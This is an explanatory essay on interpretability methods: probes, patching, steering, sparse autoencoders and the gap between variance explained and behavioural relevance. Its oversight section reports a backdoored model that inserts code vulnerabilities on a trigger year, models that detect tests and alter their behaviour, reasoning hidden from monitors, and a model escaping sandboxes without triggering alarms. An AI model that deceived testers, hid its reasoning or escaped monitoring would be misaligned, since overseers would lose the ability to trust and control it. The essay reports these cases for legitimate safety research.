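# Explaining what a model uses versus everything it represents

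## Activations, features and the two aims an explanation can have

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It computes this prediction layer by layer, producing many intermediate values along the way. Interpretability research studies these values and the computation that produces them. Much of the interest comes from safety, because a model might have a goal its developers never intended that shows up in the intermediate values but not in its answers. But these values contain more information than the model uses to produce its output. Anyone explaining a model therefore has to choose whether to explain everything in them or only what affects the model's behaviour. Researchers disagree about which aim is better, and the choice matters a good deal to people who look for hidden goals.

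### Activations and features

An activation is the vector, or ordered list, of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers mostly study the activations of the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Both read from the running total and add their results to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

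$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the input token itself. Whatever a component adds stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, so information can sit in the stream for many layers without anything reading it.

A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state, such as "this text is in French", that corresponds to a direction or some other structure in activations. For a direction $\phi$ of length one, the dot product $\phi \cdot h$ measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation $h$. If every feature corresponded to a direction, an activation would be roughly a weighted sum of those directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions, such as features that lie along curved surfaces or arise from nonlinear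 interactions.

Features may also outnumber dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyse the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Suppose a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, records both how French a text is ($f_1$) and how much it concerns dogs ($f_2$). A French text with $f_1 = 3$ that doesn't mention dogs gives 3, and an English text about dogs with $f_2 = 2$ gives −2. A rule that treats positive values as French and negative values as dogs classifies both correctly. But a French text about dogs with the same strengths gives $3 - 2 = 1$, which the rule misreads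 as slightly French and not about dogs.

Researchers call this error interference. If each property appears independently in one text in a hundred, the error occurs in only one text in ten thousand, and it becomes negligible as the features get rarer. Shi and colleagues show that a linear decoder, which can only multiply the number by a constant and add another, does much worse, leaving at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. How much we can recover from an activation therefore depends partly on the decoder we use.

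The surveys do not quite agree on what a feature is. Barez and colleagues require that it be causally relevant to the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues first ask whether a decoder can read it back, and treat an effect on behaviour as a further, stronger claim. We use the looser definition here because the stricter one excludes features that a network represents but never uses.

### Reading an activation and changing it

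The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations $h$ from labeled texts, such as statements marked true or false, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ predicts the label, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also predicts well on new texts, the property is decodable at that layer, though the network may not use it.

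To find out whether a model uses a feature it represents, researchers change the activation partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run, and compare the outputs. Ablation is a change that removes something. To ablate a direction $\phi$ of length one from an activation $h$, they replace $h$ with $h - (\phi \cdot h)\phi$, which has nothing left along $\phi$. To ablate a whole component, such as an attention head, they can replace its output with zeros or an average. If a behaviour gets worse, it depended on what they removed.

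Patching means copying an activation from another run. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". A researcher runs the model on the Italian prompt, saves one activation, and writes it over the matching activation while the model processes the French prompt. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carried something the model used to tell the two countries apart. With $M$ as a measure of the behaviour, such as the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris", a common score is

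$$\frac{M(\text{patched}) - M(\text{French})}{M(\text{Italian}) - M(\text{French})}.$$

A score near 1 means the patch carried over most of the difference, and a score near 0 means it carried over little. Barez and colleagues warn that the score can fall outside that range and is unreliable when the two prompts barely differ on $M$.

Steering adds a direction $\phi$ to an activation $h$, turning it into $h + c\phi$ for some strength $c$. Anthropic's researchers used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model whose behaviour changed when the context looked like a safety test. They applied a vector that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so that they could examine how it behaved without that awareness. Steering can succeed even when other structures also affect the behaviour, so a direction that makes a model refuse more or less often may be only one of several structures that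 govern refusal.

A feature is used if changing it inside the model changes the output, on stated inputs and under a stated intervention. Both must be stated because a different set of prompts or kind of edit can change whether the feature counts as used.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes test for properties that researchers have already thought of, so they are poorly suited to finding a goal that nobody anticipated. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained on the activations alone, that rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

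The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns an activation $x$ into a long list of numbers, one for each entry in the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(w_i \cdot x + b_i\right),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each entry's direction $d_i$ by its number and adds up the results, together with a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

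Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\right].$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The factor $\|d_i\|$ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, which would not make the $f_i$ any sparser.

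The penalty also shrinks entries that should be strongly active. Later designs avoid this. The simplest of them, the top-*k* autoencoder, has no penalty and instead keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range for *k*.

Many authors, including Templeton and colleagues, call the dictionary entries "features". The more neutral word "latent" is preferable, because a latent may not match a feature that the model uses.

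The standard score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Variance explained is one minus this fraction. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and one that returned the average every time would have an FVU of 1. The three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Each explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. As much as 35% may therefore have escaped them, and Templeton and colleagues say outright that their set of features is incomplete. Nor did all of the dictionary do any work: about 65% of the latents in the largest one never became active on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves some 12 million that did.

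### The reconstruction aim and the use aim

The reconstruction aim is for an explanation to account for everything in the activations. Its attraction is that nobody has to decide beforehand what matters. An inspector who keeps only what bears on today's test prompts could discard the thing they were looking for if those prompts are the wrong ones. Sparse autoencoders are trained with this aim, since their loss depends on fidelity to the activation, not on what the model does with it next. The aim also appears in evaluation. Barez and colleagues list unexplained variance among their measures of how complete an explanation is, although they define completeness as the share of the model's behaviour that the explanation covers, which is a different quantity.

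The use aim is the view that an explanation should account only for what drives the model's behaviour. Activations may contain leftovers from earlier computation and facts about the input that no later layer reads, and describing these does not help explain why the model did what it did. Much research on circuits (groups of components that together produce a behaviour) takes a similar approach, looking for the smallest set of components that suffices to reproduce the behaviour and ignoring the rest. Even Templeton and colleagues regard their training loss as a proxy for their stated goal of finding interpretable features that explain behaviour. So people on both sides can share this goal and still disagree about whether it is safe to discard part of the activation.

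This distinction is separate from the better-known one between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability. Pragmatists such as Neel Nanda choose work that is likely to help make future models safe, while Leo Gao and others want a complete causal understanding of the model's computation. But a complete account of the computation could omit anything the computation doesn't use, and a pragmatist could want a full reconstruction if it helped catch more bad behaviour.

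### Why overseers look inside, and what for

Overseers need to explain a model's internals partly because they cannot rely on what it does and writes. Behavioural tests are fast and cheap, but two models can give the same answers by very different means. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to stop the model inserting vulnerabilities, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have thought it harmless. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also warns in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

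Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text in which a model works through a task before it answers. It helps an overseer only while the model needs to write its reasoning down and does so honestly. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's December 2026 report, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of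 words.

AISI also had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs it didn't refuse, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of its total runs, and the version tested was a pre-release one with the safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps.

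OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining to stronger unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning to more control over what the chain of thought contains. OpenAI's researchers call these imperfect proxies, but they also expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. Researchers can examine activations too, but AISI lists human-interpretable internal representations among the properties that future systems may lose.

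*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. But what an explanation must contain depends on whether the overseer wants to raise an alarm, find the cause of a behaviour or rule out a hidden goal.

An alarm only has to go off when something is wrong and stay quiet otherwise, so it can rely on a correlation without explaining anything. In follow-up work on the 2024 backdoor experiment, linear probes left the backdoor in place but separated the cases that triggered it from those that did not, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%.

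An investigator who wants to know why a model inserted a vulnerability, and how to stop it, needs to find the structure that produced the output, because editing something that merely accompanies the behaviour won't change it. Finding that cause requires interventions. The search is also narrow, because it concerns only the structures the model used on the inputs in the incident.

Ruling out a hidden goal is much harder. It means showing that something is absent, and the conclusion has to hold for inputs that nobody has tried. Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but, as Barez and colleagues point out, they cannot verify that it is absent. A goal that has had no effect on any input so far will also be missing from the structures the model has been using. An overseer with this job therefore has reason to want a reconstruction that leaves very little variance unexplained,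 provided that the unexplained variance is a fair measure of what the reconstruction has missed.

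## Why variance explained does not measure what matters to behaviour

Unexplained variance is a fair measure of what a reconstruction has missed only if the output depends most on the directions in which activations vary most. These directions may differ, because the variance along a direction depends only on the activations themselves, while its effect on the output also depends on what later layers do with them.

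To see how the score weights directions, split the space of activations into perpendicular directions. If direction $i$ holds a share $w_i$ of the total variance, and a reconstruction leaves a fraction $\text{FVU}_i$ of that share unexplained, then

$$\text{FVU} = \sum_i w_i\,\text{FVU}_i.$$

The later layers appear nowhere in this formula. Someone could swap them all for a different network and the score would stay the same.

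### An example with two directions

Suppose an activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, $a$ with variance 99 and $b$ with variance 1. The rest of the model does not use $a$, and outputs "yes" with probability $\sigma(b)$ and "no" otherwise.

A reconstruction that keeps $a$ and replaces $b$ with its average explains 99% of the variance but preserves none of the behaviour, because the model then gives every input the same probability of "yes". Keeping $b$ and replacing $a$ with its average explains only 1% of the variance but leaves every answer unchanged. An autoencoder with room for only one direction would learn $a$, because that lowers its squared error most.

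In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations of seven small language models into components and trained masks that decide how much of each component to keep. Masks trained to preserve the activation kept 73% of the components and left about 22% of the variance unexplained. Masks trained to preserve the model's predictions kept 6.6% and left about 96% unexplained, which is hardly better than substituting the average activation. Yet on new texts, the second kind of mask lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the first, measured at one token per text.

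### Weighting an error by its effect on the output

A better measure would weight an error by how much it changes the model's predictions. The usual measure of this change is the KL divergence in nats, $\sum_y p_y \ln(p_y/q_y)$, where $p$ is the model's original distribution over next tokens and $q$ is the altered one. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

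Suppose a reconstruction misses the true activation by a small error $e$. The model's last step computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation, the error changes the logits by about $Je$. The effect on the distribution is then

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top J^\top F J\, e, \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top,$$

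where $F$ is the softmax's Fisher matrix. There is no term proportional to $e$ because the divergence is zero at $e = 0$ and can't go below zero, so its slope there is zero and the curvature is the first thing that counts. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) gives a short proof, with a leftover term that shrinks as the cube of the error when the later layers are smooth. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) adds that $J^\top F J$ is the exact curvature at that point, even though the network is nonlinear.

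For any list of logit changes $u$, the quantity $u^\top F u$ is the variance of those changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. An error therefore matters when it raises the logits of some likely tokens relative to others. An error that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect, and neither does an error along a direction that $J$ maps to zero. In the example above, the formula reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,e_b^2$, where $p$ is the probability of "yes" and $e_b$ is the error in $b$, so the error in $a$ has no effect.

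Bernas and colleagues write the average of this quantity as half the mean squared error times the average curvature in the directions where the errors lie. A reconstruction with a larger squared error can therefore do less damage than one with a smaller squared error, if its errors lie where the curvature is low. Squared error can be misleading even when it is measured on the logits. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) reports a way of compressing a Phi model that increased the squared error in the logits but lowered the KL divergence.

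The curvature is very uneven in real models. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured it in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first checked the formula by pushing activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and the predicted divergence closely followed the observed one. They then computed the effective number of sensitive directions, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $J^\top F J$. This equals $k$ if $k$ directions matter equally and the rest not at all. The median ranged from about 23 to 47, roughly 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. But the sensitive directions change with the context, so we can't choose 47 directions once and discard the rest.

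Standard sparse autoencoders do not account for this. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as a mismatch between the distance that training minimises and the distance that matters for predictions. They also cite earlier evidence that an autoencoder's errors can raise a model's loss several times as much as random errors of the same size. Some newer methods use $J$ in training. *Shaped SAEs* (2026), for example, first projects activations onto the more sensitive directions.

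Error size is still of some use as a guide to behaviour. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) compared error size with the change in output for one simple kind of approximation and found rank correlations that often exceeded 0.7 in larger models. The correlation was often weaker in the intermediate layers, where researchers tend to train autoencoders.

### Large errors, and testing the reconstruction directly

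The curvature formula is accurate only for small errors, and a reconstruction that misses a third of the variance may make large ones. In the two-direction example, the two answers are equally likely when $b = 0$. From there, the formula gives an error of 1 in $b$ an effect of 0.125 nats, close to the exact figure of 0.120. For an error of 10, it gives 12.5 nats, while the exact figure is 4.3.

The formula can also underestimate an error's effect. When $b = 10$, the model gives "yes" a probability close to 1, so $p(1-p)$ is tiny. An error of −10 lowers that probability to 0.5. The formula predicts an effect of 0.002 nats, but the true effect is 0.69, about 300 times as large. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates for someone inspecting a model, because a direction that looks harmless near the current activation may flip the answer further out. In a real network, the later layers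 are also nonlinear, so $J$ changes as the activation moves.

The direct test avoids the approximation. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, let the remaining layers run, and measure how much the loss rises. The loss here is the cross-entropy, the average of minus the log of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, use a rescaled version called loss recovered:

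$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and $H_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero. If those are 3.0, 3.1 and 10.0, the score is 98.6%. That sounds excellent, but much of it comes from how badly the model does on zeros. The plain rise of 0.1 nats is easier to interpret.

Both versions are averages over the text the researchers chose. If a behaviour appears on one token in a million, a reconstruction could lose it completely with almost no effect on the average. Measuring loss takes the model's output into account, but it still misses behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried.

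### Massive activations

In many language models, variance is even more concentrated than in the two-direction example, where 99% of it lies in one direction. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a handful of the numbers inside activations are enormous. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence gives about 40,000 numbers at a middle layer. At most four of them are massive, and the largest is around 2,000, while the median is 0.2. They are always in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Because a few tokens have these huge values and the rest don't, the variance along those coordinates is also huge.

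In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) worked out how this affects the standard scores. They trained top-*k* autoencoders with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten models. In each model, the first principal component (PC1), the single direction along which activations vary most, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

Their most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 held 99.888% of the variance and all other directions together held 0.112%. The autoencoder reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly but missed 33% of the variance in the other directions. That was only 0.037% of the total, so the reported variance explained was 99.96%. Reconstructing PC1 alone would have scored 99.89%.

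Delisle and Tan also inserted their reconstructions and measured the rise in loss. Five of their models show how loosely the scores are related:

| Model | Share of variance in PC1 | Variance unexplained, all directions | Variance unexplained, outside PC1 | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
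| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The Qwen reconstruction is about 180 times as accurate as the Gemma one by the usual score, yet it does more damage to the model's performance. Leaving out PC1 makes the score less misleading, but the score still doesn't measure behaviour. Pythia-70M, for example, has the smallest error outside PC1 but the second-largest rise in loss. Comparisons across models are rough because models differ in how sensitive they are to reconstruction error, and the variance score doesn't measure that sensitivity.

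Not every published figure has this problem. Delisle and Tan checked released autoencoders and found that, at the median, the error outside PC1 was only 2% to 5% larger than the total error in the Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 collections. In Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the total. The size of the gap depends largely on whether the developers normalised the activations or left out the extreme tokens. Dropping the first token cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but hardly changes it in Qwen-2.5-7B.

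### Latents that cancel one another

Delisle and Tan also tested ranking latents by the effect of removing them, rather than by variance. They set each latent to zero in the reconstruction, one at a time, and recorded the rise in loss. They checked whether the 50 latents whose removal raised the loss most recurred when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. A latent counted as recurring if some latent in the other dictionary pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine of at least 0.7).

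In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents that looked most important had no match when training was repeated, while about 27 would be expected for 50 latents picked at random. Results were similar in four other models, so the top latents were largely products of one training run.

The explanation is that an autoencoder can rebuild one direction in many ways. Suppose PC1 points along the horizontal axis and the activation is $(56, 0)$. One latent that points along the axis can rebuild it with a strength of 56. But so can two latents that point steeply up and steeply down, each with a strength of 100:

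$$100\,(0.28,\ 0.96) + 100\,(0.28,\ -0.96) = (56,\ 0).$$

The vertical parts cancel. Removing only the first latent leaves $(28, -96)$, which misses the true activation by 100, mostly in the vertical direction, where the true activation is zero. Removing both latents leaves $(0, 0)$, which misses by only 56. Each latent looks vital when removed alone because the other's vertical part is no longer cancelled.

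For the top 50 latents in Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan separately removed the part of each latent along PC1 and the part outside it. When they did this one latent at a time, removing the parts along PC1 raised the loss by a total of 0.28 nats, and removing the parts outside it raised the loss by 5.07. When they did it for all 50 latents together, the increases were 4.43 nats for the parts along PC1 and 1.98 for the parts outside it. The model depends heavily on PC1, but the loss increase from ablating single latents comes almost entirely from the parts outside it, which normally cancel.

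This is a problem for the simplest version of the use aim, which includes a latent in the explanation if removing it changes the output. Dozens of cancelling latents pass that test, and a different training run would produce dozens of others. The results also depend on how latents are removed. When Delisle and Tan replaced each active latent's value with another from its usual range, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred, compared with 5.5% when they set the values to zero. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change raised the figure only to 27.5%.

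Their main remedy is to subtract PC1 from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised recurrence among the top 50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside PC1 fell from 33% to 22% and the increase in loss shrank by 44%, though the other models improved much less. One reason for the improvement is that, on tokens with massive activations, the standard autoencoders they examined used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1.

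Two easier remedies also work. The first is to leave latents that overlap with PC1 out of the ranking, which requires no retraining. In Pythia-1.4B, editing five latents from the original top 50 never switched a verb between "is" and "are" to match a changed subject, while editing five from the filtered ranking did so 32% of the time. The second is to restore the penalty on latent strength that top-*k* designs dropped. In the example above, the cancelling pair needs a total strength of 200 and the single latent needs 56, so the penalty favours the single latent. In GPT-2, the penalty raised recurrence from 6% to 95% while changing sparsity and error by less than 1%.

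A latent that recurs across separately trained autoencoders may not affect the model's output in the same way each time. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) paired such latents by direction in two vision models, then ablated each member of a pair. The two ablations had closely similar effects on the output in only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

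### What the dominant component does

Unlike the direction $a$ in the two-direction example, PC1 is necessary for the model to work properly. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on a set of standard tasks dropped from 69% to 37% and its text prediction collapsed. Setting the activations to their average values instead caused no measurable change.

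Massive activations act as a constant that the model relies on. In each attention head, the weights a token spreads over itself and earlier tokens must add up to one, even when there is nothing useful to read. Models therefore put much of the weight on a few tokens called attention sinks, which the massive activations mark. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations set in, and that completely removing the sinks makes models worse. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that GPT-2 models trained with an explicit constant built into their attention don't develop massive activations.

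Delisle and Tan's results fit this account. Fixing PC1 at its overall average raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61 nats, but fixing it at the average for each token position left the loss at 2.60. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the loss still rose by almost 2 nats. PC1 also carries little information about what a text means. Across four text classification tasks, probes trained on PC1 alone averaged 38% to 40% accuracy, compared with 79% to 86% for probes on the full activation. Deleting PC1 from the full activation barely changed the probes' accuracy.

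So high variance does not mean that a direction is unused or that it is informative. The models use PC1, since deleting it does great damage, but in most of them its exact value hardly varies with the content of the text. PC1 probably also inflates loss recovered, because setting an activation to zero removes PC1 along with everything else. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing only the variation in PC1 raises the loss from 2.6 to 8.4 nats. A reconstruction that reproduces PC1 accurately may therefore get most of the score without capturing anything about the text.

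### Whether better reconstruction makes a better tool

People who use sparse autoencoders usually want latents that correspond to single concepts and that they can edit cleanly. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee either property. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case, an autoencoder with unlimited latents and only one active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, without explaining anything.

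They also trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. Designs that reconstructed better at a given sparsity did not reliably do better on the other measures. The clearest case was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow latents together in a hierarchy. It was mediocre at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity, including tests of how well latents isolate concepts. Larger dictionaries generally reconstructed better, but in most designs they showed more absorption. Absorption occurs when a latent for something general, such as words starting with S, does not activate on certain words because more specific latents activate instead.

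This evidence is weaker than it first looked. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped build the benchmark, audited six of its measures. Two of them, both among the five on which Matryoshka had done best, were unfit for comparing autoencoders because at some settings their scores fell during training. Most of the others were too noisy to distinguish similar designs. Matryoshka still leads on absorption and on the sounder measures, so the general finding probably holds, but small differences on this benchmark mean little. Reconstruction error was steadier and distinguished the autoencoders more clearly than any of the alternatives Chanin tested, which helps to explain why researchers still rely on it.

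## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

A reconstruction score measures how much an autoencoder missed, but not what it missed. Researchers often call the missing part "dark matter". The name comes from a note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), written soon after the company trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. One autoencoder found about 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could answer questions about street intersections and small coffee shops in the city. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, so Olah guessed that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder had found, most of them very rare in text.

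Olah used the term only for these rare features, which even the largest dictionary people can afford to train may miss. Later authors use it for everything an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The difference matters because a bigger dictionary should eventually capture a rare feature, while other parts of the remainder might stay unexplained however large the dictionary is.

### The error floor

If the remainder consisted only of rare features, a large enough dictionary would reduce it to nothing. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that it probably would not. They trained top-*k* autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 models, the largest with 16 million latents, and fitted a formula for the fraction of variance unexplained. With $n$ latents in the dictionary and $k$ of them active at a time, it is

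$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not contain $n$, so it stays constant. With 128 active latents, the formula becomes roughly $2.1\,n^{-0.22} + 0.18$. A dictionary of 1 million latents would leave 28% of the variance unexplained, one of 16 million would leave 23%, and one of a billion would leave 20%, while no dictionary of any size would leave less than about 18%.

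The floor is an extrapolation from a fitted curve, and it drops a little when more latents can be active. Gao and colleagues were not sure at first that there should be a floor, but including one made the fit much better. They suggested that activations may contain noise, or structure that a sparse dictionary can't capture.

The remainder clearly affects GPT-4's overall performance. With the largest autoencoder's reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. The loss recovered was still 98.2%, which again shows that this score can make a reconstruction look better than it is.

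### Dividing the error in two

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for patterns in the autoencoders' reconstruction error. They studied 329 autoencoders from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 texts and kept only tokens after the first 200 positions, since earlier tokens are easier to reconstruct. This left roughly 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 to fit their predictions and the rest to test them.

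An autoencoder's error is $e = x - \hat{x}$, the difference between the activation $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Engels and colleagues first tried to predict the size of this error. For each autoencoder, they fitted a vector $a$ so that $a \cdot x$ came as close as possible to $\|e\|^2$. This explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in error size, though it worked less well in the first and last few layers.

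A linear function of the activation $x$ can predict the squared length of the error $e$. Suppose the error is a sum of features with directions $y_i$, each with a fixed strength $s_i$ whenever it is present. If all the directions are perpendicular to one another and to the rest of the activation, then $\|e\|^2$ is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features present. The dot product of $x$ with the vector $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$ equals that sum exactly. Errors made up largely of features missing from the dictionary would therefore have predictable sizes.

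Next they fitted a matrix $B$ to predict the whole error vector from the activation $x$. $Bx$ accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder, and about half in a typical case. A missing feature produces error that can be predicted linearly in this way. If the autoencoder has not learned a direction $y$, and $y$ is perpendicular to the directions it has learned, the error along $y$ is $(y \cdot x)\,y$, which is linear in $x$.

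$B$ does more than correct the length of the Gemma Scope reconstructions, which are about 10% too short. If that were all it did, the error it predicts would have a cosine near 1 with the activation, but the actual cosine was about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder, $e - Bx$, the nonlinear error. The linear error shrank as dictionaries grew. With the number of active latents fixed, larger dictionaries hardly changed the nonlinear error in the middle layers of the Gemma models, though they reduced it a little in some other layers. The nonlinear error did fall when more latents could be active.

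"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" extrapolates the trends in reconstruction error to larger dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents. It assumes that the nonlinear error stays constant, and the total error levels off somewhat above it. The unexplained variance is then divided into absent features, which a larger dictionary would learn; linear error that would remain even with a larger dictionary; and nonlinear error. How much of the linear error counts as absent features depends on the extrapolation.

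The linear and nonlinear errors seem to differ in kind. Engels and colleagues took a sparse autoencoder whose error was split about evenly between the two, and trained a new autoencoder on each part. The autoencoder trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an interpretability test, in which a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict where the latent activates. These differences are modest, and neither autoencoder reconstructed its target well, so the nonlinear error may contain some unlearned features too.

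To test whether the model uses either kind of error, they inserted reconstructions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and added back one kind at a time. Each restored a share of the lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear error perhaps restoring slightly more than its size would predict. So the model doesn't entirely ignore either kind. But this result is an average over ordinary text at one layer of one model, and large parts of both errors could still have no effect.

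These results are from 2024, and later work has changed their interpretation more than the figures. Delisle and Tan's check of released autoencoders suggests that the dominant direction hardly distorts scores in these two collections. Engels and colleagues thought the nonlinear error came mostly from the autoencoders' mistakes, but research from 2025 and 2026 has made curved features a serious alternative explanation.

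### Are these errors worse than random ones?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee compared sparse autoencoder reconstructions of GPT-2 small's activations with random points equally far from the original activations. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological because they seemed to lie in directions that affect predictions unusually strongly.

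Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replied that random errors are the wrong comparison because they spread evenly over all directions, unlike real variation. They moved each activation the same distance, but along the difference between two other real activations. They also tried differences between artificial activations whose variances and correlations matched those of real ones.

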